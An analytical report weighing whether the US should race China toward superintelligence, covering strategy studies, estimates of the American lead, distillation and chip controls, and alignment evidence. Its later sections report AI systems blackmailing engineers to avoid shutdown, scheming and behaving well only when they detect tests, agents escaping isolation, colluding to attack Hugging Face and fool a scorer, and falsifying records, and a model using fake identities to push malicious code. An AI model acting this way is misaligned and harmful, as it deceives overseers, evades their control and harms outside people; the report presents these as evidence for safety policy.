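*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants included senior government officials. RAND has also used the method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members.

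This format provides little evidence about whether to race, because the exercise starts after the crisis has begun and players cannot avoid whatever led to it. Girven says the aim is to prepare rather than predict, by finding out what decisions, capabilities and plans officials would need.

The number of runs is also small. If half of all such groups would ask China for help after an attack by rogue AI, four groups would still all make the same choice one time in eight.

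War games are better evidence about people than about AI. If experienced officials could not agree in two hours on who may order a data centre to shut down, that would be a serious problem for a plan that relied on a quick pause, however likely a rogue AI is.

### Which strategy suits which world

Some researchers compare whole strategies instead of playing out one story. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, by Martin and colleagues (2024), which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites as one of the works most similar to it, considers three:

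- Cooperative Development: several developers build AI under national and international rules, and use it to strengthen the world's defences before dangerous systems spread.
- Strategic Advantage: the United States or a coalition of allies nationalises its AI laboratories, formally or in effect, and races to build aligned AI first.
- Global Moratorium: states jointly slow or halt development above a certain level of capability until they can safely continue.

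Martin and colleagues ask how well each would work depending on two unknowns. One is the time until transformative AI, meaning systems that could fully replace a human remote worker. The other is the difficulty of alignment, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, existing techniques are enough. Levels 4 to 7 call for techniques that are still experimental, and levels 8 to 10 for a fundamentally new approach, if alignment is possible at all. In simplified form, their chart favours these strategies:

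| Time to transformative AI | Alignment easy (1–3) | Alignment moderately hard (4–7) | Alignment very hard (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic Advantage | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development, or Strategic Advantage around levels 5–6 | Global Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |

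Cooperative Development does badly when time is short, because legislatures need years to write rules and societies need years to adopt new defences. A single state-backed project can move faster and keep the most dangerous systems out of circulation. But it has to get alignment right quickly, so it does best when alignment is tractable. If alignment is very hard, the contest becomes the suicide race that Tegmark describes. And if transformative AI is decades away, a country that starts racing now will alarm its rivals for years without gaining its advantage any sooner.

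The moderately hard cases are less clear. A central project can put as much effort into alignment as it likes, whereas a cooperative system has to get several competing firms to meet a standard, so Martin and colleagues extend Strategic Advantage to longer timelines around levels 5 and 6. They also warn that the pressure to cut back on safety is worse when alignment is harder.

Racing looks best in a narrower range of cases than the table suggests. Martin and colleagues think a moratorium becomes more attractive if transformative AI is extremely close, even when alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse. Writing in 2024, they gave 2027 as an example of an extremely early date. By this reasoning, anyone who now expects transformative AI within a year or two should take a moratorium more seriously.

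The chart reflects its makers' judgement, on the assumptions that the reader starts out indifferent between the three strategies and that all three are feasible. Martin and colleagues separately rank Cooperative Development as the easiest to get governments to adopt and a moratorium as the hardest.

Martin and colleagues also ask how easily a government could switch strategies. A government that begins with Cooperative Development can later take over its laboratories or tighten its rules into a moratorium. Leaving Strategic Advantage is much harder, because by then the rival probably has its own crash programme, and it has little reason to trust an offer to stop. They therefore suggest that an uncertain government should start with the more flexible approach if circumstances allow.

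This leads to a serious objection to racing. A government has to commit to racing before it knows how hard alignment is. If alignment turns out to be very hard, the government will be following the worst possible strategy and will struggle to abandon it. On this view, the commitment could be justified only if the government were nearly certain that alignment is tractable.

How much certainty a government needs before racing depends on whether restraint would work. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that alignment is too hard for any hurried project, and that a moratorium would then prevent catastrophe if it held. If the moratorium had a 50 per cent chance of holding, racing would add 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If it had a 10 per cent chance, racing would add only two points, because somebody would probably build the misaligned system anyway. Martin and colleagues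 think a failed moratorium might be much worse than no attempt if it slowed only the most careful developers.

### Nine visions and four scenarios

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divides the options more finely. It describes nine "strategic visions", which differ in how much the government is involved, how centralised AI development is, and how rival powers treat one another. It rates each vision for feasibility and for its effect on three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and the concentration of power in a small group. Katzke and Futerman expect the same three dangers from a race.

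Delaney and colleagues call their ratings subjective. Their most practical finding is that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of the visions, while a larger American lead over China is less valuable under those that try to preserve a balance of power between countries. A government that has not chosen a strategy can therefore improve security without much regret, but setting out to widen its lead would partly commit it to a strategy.

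The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to dangerous AI development, published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* in May 2025. It compares the national project with three other scenarios. Under Light-Touch, private firms develop AI with little government intervention, much as they do now. Under Threat of Sabotage, states hold one another back by threatening to attack AI projects. Under Off Switch and Halt, they build the means to stop development everywhere and eventually use them. MIRI's researchers rated the risks as follows:

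| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Harmful lock-in means bad values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship. The national project does well only on misuse, because one government would keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and other outsiders.

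MIRI's researchers regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and many of their ratings follow from that. A reader who thinks alignment is easy would lower the figures in the first column, but the national project would still carry more risk of war and lock-in than the light-touch approach. The good ratings for a halt apply only if it works. MIRI lists the difficulty of achieving a halt as a separate drawback, so a government could not choose between the scenarios from the table alone.

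MIRI identifies seven ways for the national project to fail: too small a lead, the spread of dangerous capabilities, war, limits in hardware or software, misalignment, failure to gain a decisive advantage, and failures of governance. Some details go beyond the usual debate about racing. The measures needed to stop every other country from building superintelligence might be technically impossible, or too invasive for the public to accept. A government might also build superintelligence and then not use it for fear that someone would abuse the power. The failures differ greatly in severity. If progress stalled for lack of computing power, for example, the project would waste its money, but nobody would lose control of anything.

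It would be a mistake to use the list to estimate the project's chance of success. If the project had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each failure, given that it had avoided the earlier ones, its chance of success would be 21 per cent. The same assumption gave 33 per cent for the five conditions for a safe win. The figure here is lower mostly because the list divides the plan into more pieces, and smaller pieces should get higher probabilities.

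MIRI is somewhat more hopeful than Martin and colleagues about changing course. It suggests that a national project that came to see its strategy as too dangerous could start designing the technology needed to enforce a halt. The two assessments are compatible if stopping is easier at home than abroad. A president could order a centralised project to stop, but would still have to persuade a rival to stop after it had spent years trying to catch up.

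### What researchers and the public think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median rose to 10 per cent when the question specified that the outcome would result from humans' inability to control AI, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen. Different respondents answered each version, and the wording seems to have affected the answers as much as any settled belief about the risk.

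The averages, about 16 and 19 per cent, were much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Roussel and colleagues used a risk of 15 per cent in their model of a race, which is close to the averages. If they instead use 5 per cent, the median answer to the broader question, the trailing state is much less willing to agree to a mutual pause.

Only about 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and they answered when AI systems were far weaker than they are today. Experts in building AI also may not be experts in forecasting its effects. Most importantly, Grace and colleagues asked respondents about the overall risk, but a government deciding whether to race would need to know how much racing would increase it.

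Polls suggest that few Americans want faster AI development at the expense of safety. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group led by Max Tegmark, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Gallup ran another poll that year with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness. In that poll, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The sponsors have quite different aims for AI policy, so one group's wording probably doesn't fully explain the preference for caution.

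Neither figure measures what Americans would want if they believed China would carry on regardless, the situation advocates of racing have in mind. The polls bear more directly on legitimacy, because a government that cut back safety rules to win the race could not assume its voters had agreed to the risk.

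## How large the American lead is and how long it lasts

How cautious the United States can be depends partly on how far ahead it is. Analysts estimate the lead from test scores, computing power, and what they can learn about unreleased models.

### Measuring the gap in months

The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. To measure the gap, Epoch takes the best Chinese model, finds the first American model that scored as well on an index of many benchmarks, and counts the months between their release dates.

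Government testers get similar results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model did worse in the centre's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested, and private tests are useful because a developer may have trained its model on questions like the public ones. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and Amodei puts it at six to twelve.

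A single release can greatly change estimates of the American lead. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the commanding American lead gone. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose. But the think tank CFR reported that American and British government testers judged K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth in one independent ranking because American companies had released newer models, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). The gap tends to look smallest just after a Chinese release, so an average over several years is a better guide than any one comparison.

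Release dates also understate the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds about two months to Epoch AI's average because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out, which would make the lead about nine months. The two months are one writer's personal estimate, and neither government can be sure what unreleased models the other country's laboratories have.

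### What a seven-month lead is worth

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by task length, meaning the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If two countries are on the same trend and one is *L* months ahead, then:

Ratio of task lengths = 2^(*L*/3.6)

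| Lead | Doublings | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 6.7 | about 100 |

A seven-month lead therefore means that the leader's best model can manage tasks nearly four times as long as the follower's can, for example 28 hours compared with a little over seven.

The conversion is rough. Epoch AI's seven months come from a mixture of benchmarks, and the Chinese lag on METR's tasks could be longer or shorter. METR's scores are also noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That 13-fold range for one model is much wider than the fourfold gap between the countries. Lee adds that METR's tasks are well defined and easy to check, unlike much real work. Power also doesn't grow in proportion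 to task length. The ability to handle tasks four times as long might change nothing of military importance, or it might be just enough to break into a well-defended network.

The gap in ability that a month's lead represents also depends on the speed of progress. When task length doubles every seven months, a model with a seven-month lead can handle tasks only twice as long. The British estimates of the lead fell from about eight months to about five and a half, but if frontier progress doubled in speed over the same period, five and a half months would represent as much progress as 11 months did before. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that Chinese models came closer in ability. But a government that wanted to use its lead for testing, legislation or negotiation would still have lost two and a half months.

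### What computing power alone would give

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated how large the American lead should be based on computing power. According to ChinaTalk's explanation of the calculation, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Given how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) shortens this lead by about 6.5 months.

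Sixteen is four doublings, so the calculation implies that each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months:

Lead from computing power, in months = 3.25 × log₂(American computing power / Chinese computing power)

On this scale, 6.5 months is two doublings, so 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap Epoch AI measures, but the match does not strongly confirm the estimate. IFP had little evidence for its estimate of distillation's effect, and ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese laboratories also gain from American work in other ways. If they do, the gap should be smaller than 6.5 months, unless computing power adds more to the lead than IFP assumed.

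Some safety measures would shorten the American lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that proposed American safety laws, which mostly require testing and disclosure, would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. That would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold, which by IFP's arithmetic would shorten the lead by about three days. A six-month pause would shorten it far more.

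The formula can also be used to check Anthropic's claim that the right policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ending distillation would be enough for a 12-month lead. A 24-month lead would require about 170 times as much computing power as China has. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the Chinese chip designer Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A hundredfold advantage would give a lead of about 22 months. The upper part of Anthropic's range is therefore reachable only if China loses almost all access to foreign chips as well as to American models, and only if the chips it already has are left out of the calculation.

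### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer asks it many questions, records its answers and any reasoning it shows, and trains another model to imitate them. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

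American companies object when competitors distill their models. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described a report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with its models. By September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Anthropic itself decided which exchanges counted as distillation, and it has a commercial interest in stopping them. Toner notes that the American companies considered distillation a breach of their terms of service. Chinese officials defended it to their American counterparts as a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

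Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its model refuses to answer. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Cutting 180 million messages by 90 per cent would leave 18 million, which is more than the total in the earlier report, while cutting them by 99 per cent would leave 1.8 million.

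Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the new defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of Chinese resellers who provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of whom also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning offers the least protection in programming, which is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research. A customer can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and a competitor can check the resulting code by running it.

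Researchers disagree about how much distillation helps. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the first campaigns Anthropic disclosed had very mixed effects. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that a stronger model's outputs do not always improve a weaker one, and may not help with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months could easily be off by several months in either direction.

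### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies get many of them anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

Other Chinese companies rent the chips in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggling another fifth, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

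In November 2026 BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule restricting such rentals. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100 chips. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, so a company can't avoid it by splitting one large job between them. BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

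Tencent's president has already said the company will train its models more slowly. Tom's Hardware reports that the American lead could grow to nine months (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). But the largest Chinese companies are believed to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find computing capacity in other countries.

If chip controls worked perfectly, China would lose all the computing power it now rents or smuggles, about 45 per cent of its supply. The American advantage in computing power would rise from 16-fold to 29-fold, which by IFP's arithmetic would add just under three months to the lead. Stopping distillation would add 6.5 months. But chip controls may matter more over time, because they also keep out the chips that China would have bought in later years.

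### Stolen models and borrowed ideas

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief all of its abilities, whereas distillation copies only some of them. ARI's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* warns that foreign states may come to target AI laboratories to steal weights. If a theft wiped out the American lead, as Aschenbrenner feared, American laboratories would probably regain it by using their larger supply of chips to build the next generation of models, unless the thief could steal those too. Benchmark rankings would not reveal the theft if the thief used the model only for internal research.

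Ideas spread without theft when researchers gossip and change jobs. Epoch AI points out that knowing something is possible also encourages others to try it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models after OpenAI showed that they worked. Followers also save money by waiting. ChinaTalk notes that specialised datasets and training environments often become much cheaper a few months after the leading laboratories buy them.

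### Whether an American slowdown would slow China

If Chinese laboratories rely heavily on American ones, they might also slow down when the Americans do. ChinaTalk examined this possibility in December 2026. It calls the relationship "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

One way to slow down is to limit the computing power that American companies may use, or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. IFP estimates that American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would eventually lose 3.25 months of their lead. Alternatively, companies could keep developing models but hold each one back for an extra six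 months of testing. Chinese laboratories would then have to wait six months longer for new models to copy, so the true gap might stay the same or widen.

How much of its lead the United States would keep during a pause depends on how fast Chinese laboratories could progress without new American models, which nobody has measured. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and stops development completely for six months. It would keep three months of its lead if China continued at its usual speed, and 5.4 months if China slowed to 60 per cent of that speed.

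If American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories would not do so at once, because they could keep learning from models already released. Some of the strongest also depend less on copying. Interconnected argues that laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from their other businesses, while independent laboratories are more desperate for data. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden its AI laboratory to distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to overtake. An American slowdown, or a successful block on distillation, might lead other Chinese companies to the same conclusion and eventually make them stronger competitors.

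Delaying a model's release also affects safety differently from slowing development. A release delay gives testers more time with each model before the public gets it, but ChinaTalk acknowledges that it does not slow the growth of capabilities. The company may already be using that model to build the next one. Limits on computing power or automated research do slow development, so they use up the lead in a way that release delays do not.

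Even if the United States could slow down safely, it might never believe that it was far enough ahead to do so. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls people in Washington telling her that tighter controls would make the country more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer. This complicates the plan to build a lead and then use it to slow down, because officials who do not name a sufficient lead in advance can always decide to wait for a bigger one, especially if they are unsure what China intends.

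### Better algorithms and self-improvement

An advantage in chips matters less if most progress comes from better methods. In a December 2026 post, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post. Kaplan also compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, though GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5. He attributed such differences to reinforcement learning.

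China has enough chips for training on that scale. A cluster of 30,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about three months. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, so a Chinese laboratory that knew exactly what to do would need about 1 per cent of the national supply.

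Anthropic argues that researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms because they must run many experiments to find one that works. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Chinese laboratories have made important discoveries about efficiency, but American laboratories can learn from those too. The United States' larger supply of chips should therefore keep it ahead in finding new methods, but won't keep those methods secret. If algorithms drive most of the progress, the lead lasts only as long as a laboratory can keep its discoveries to itself. Ord estimated that a project as secure as Los Alamos could do so for two months to two years.

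Recursive self-improvement could widen the lead quickly. METR investigated how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI systems' work on AI research. If Chinese laboratories were still progressing at the old speed, a seven-month lead would grow within a year to the equivalent of 19 months of progress at that speed.

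Chinese laboratories would probably speed up too, because Anthropic says they use American models for research as well as copying them. A company that sells its best programming model gives its rivals some of the help it gets from that model itself. It could keep the model private, but it would lose revenue, and outsiders would find it harder to judge how far ahead it was. China could also steal an automated researcher, as Aschenbrenner warned, although it would have fewer chips to run copies on. Self-improvement is therefore likely to widen the American lead in capability but make it easier to lose in a single theft.

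If AI progress speeds up equally in both countries, a given advantage in chips gives a shorter lead. IFP's estimate that a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead assumes that progress continues at its historical rate. At twice that rate, the lead would be 6.5 months, before accounting for any distillation. The United States could avoid some of this acceleration by limiting the use of AI in AI research, as in ChinaTalk's first scenario, but that would restrain the process most likely to widen its lead.

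## Whether alignment can be solved before the lead runs out

A lead gives a state time for safety work. Whether that time is enough depends on how hard alignment is, and researchers can judge that only from experiments on today's models and incidents in which those models misbehaved.

To solve alignment in time, the leading state needs a method that works on systems stronger than any it has tested, because the first superintelligence will be stronger than everything before it. It also needs evidence that the method worked. The time, computing power or capability it gives up to make the system safer has to be smaller than its lead. Even then, it would have to make sure the system followed the state's instructions and not somebody else's.

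Evidence of reliability is hard to get even from a system that hides nothing. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its developers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about three times in 1,000. A system with that record could still fail about 3,000 times a day if it carried out a million tasks a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both, which today's models often don't.

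### Training that carries over to new situations

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas. Some models blackmailed engineers who were about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour away. The researchers experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which finished their initial training before the tests became public, so the data from that training could not have described the tests. They averaged the results of three tests, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

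Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, but the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

The most efficient training data was quite unlike the tests. In these conversations, the user, rather than Claude, faces a dilemma, and Claude gives advice that follows Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and why. The table compares the results (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads).

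| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them and giving reasons | 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate was 19 per cent.

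These results are encouraging because training the model to give advice in a chat also improved its behaviour when it acted alone with software tools. The advice-trained model also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on cases that resemble the tests can hide a problem without fixing it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

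Training a model on documents can change its behaviour too. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents explaining their intended values before training them on any examples of good behaviour. In scenarios where an AI faces shutdown, misaligned behaviour fell from 54 to 7 per cent in one open-weight model and from 68 to 5 per cent in another, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*. With deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts, the rates were 14 and 48 per cent.

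OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a related approach. When researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI, the harmful effects tended to disappear once the model had also learned to reason. Documents about aligned AI did not produce substantially different scores on realistic tests. In Anthropic's experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round rewarded harmless behaviour. Training that mainly rewards correct answers may be more likely to remove the benefit. Li and colleagues have not tested their method under reinforcement learning.

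Jack Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic and researches interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), is less optimistic than these experiments might suggest. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since they had to try many datasets to find one that carried over well.

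A method for aligning superintelligence would have to carry over much further, from systems people can supervise to systems they can't. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mostly on small and medium-sized models. They have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale, and they describe aligning superintelligence as an unsolved problem.

### Models that recognise a test

A model is scheming if it secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) used deliberative alignment to train OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it behaved better when it thought so, so Schoen and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would last outside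 the laboratory.

Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the leader of another interpretability team recalls that the model scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's misalignment tests, which made it look as if the company had solved alignment. But the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it thinks are real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent. If a newer version recognises 99 per cent of tests, they will measure 0.1 per cent. The measured rate has fallen tenfold, but the model is just as likely to misbehave in real use.

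Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. A government in a race would therefore rely on tests that become less informative as its systems become more powerful.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

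The agents were trying to cheat. By the benchmark's estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of its targets were impossible to break into in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They had already worked out the answers and could have submitted them for full marks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them.

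Several details bear on alignment:

- More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.
- Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group.
- About 7 per cent of the records that the investigators examined contained falsified actions. All the cases they found were small trials of the technique.

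OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often OpenAI's public products misbehave. But a state racing to superintelligence would also depend on internal models, and would want to test their most dangerous abilities before anyone else saw them.

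The agents did not try to seize power, but Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures, that their attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents had no ambition to take over and did not see humans as obstacles. Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage even if it was no more misaligned than this one.

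The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month, when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

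These runs gave a skilled hacking model a difficult target and access to the open internet, so the rate of 10 in 122 is weak evidence about ordinary use. Willison quotes AISI as cautioning that it was uncertain how far the model understood that its targets were real.

Anthropic has had similar incidents in its own security tests. In one, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic identified two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A government would not want either fault in a system that ran its defences, even though neither requires a hidden plan.

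Some people inside the companies think the unreleased models are worse. In November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' strongest models were safe to release. Two of their concerns are that rewards for passing tests can teach a model to cheat and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher as saying that much smarter models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

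Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost. Anonymous opinions are weaker evidence than a published investigation, but these employees have seen systems that outsiders cannot test.

### Automated alignment research

The advocates hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. That depends on whether the systems are good enough at it and whether people can trust the results.

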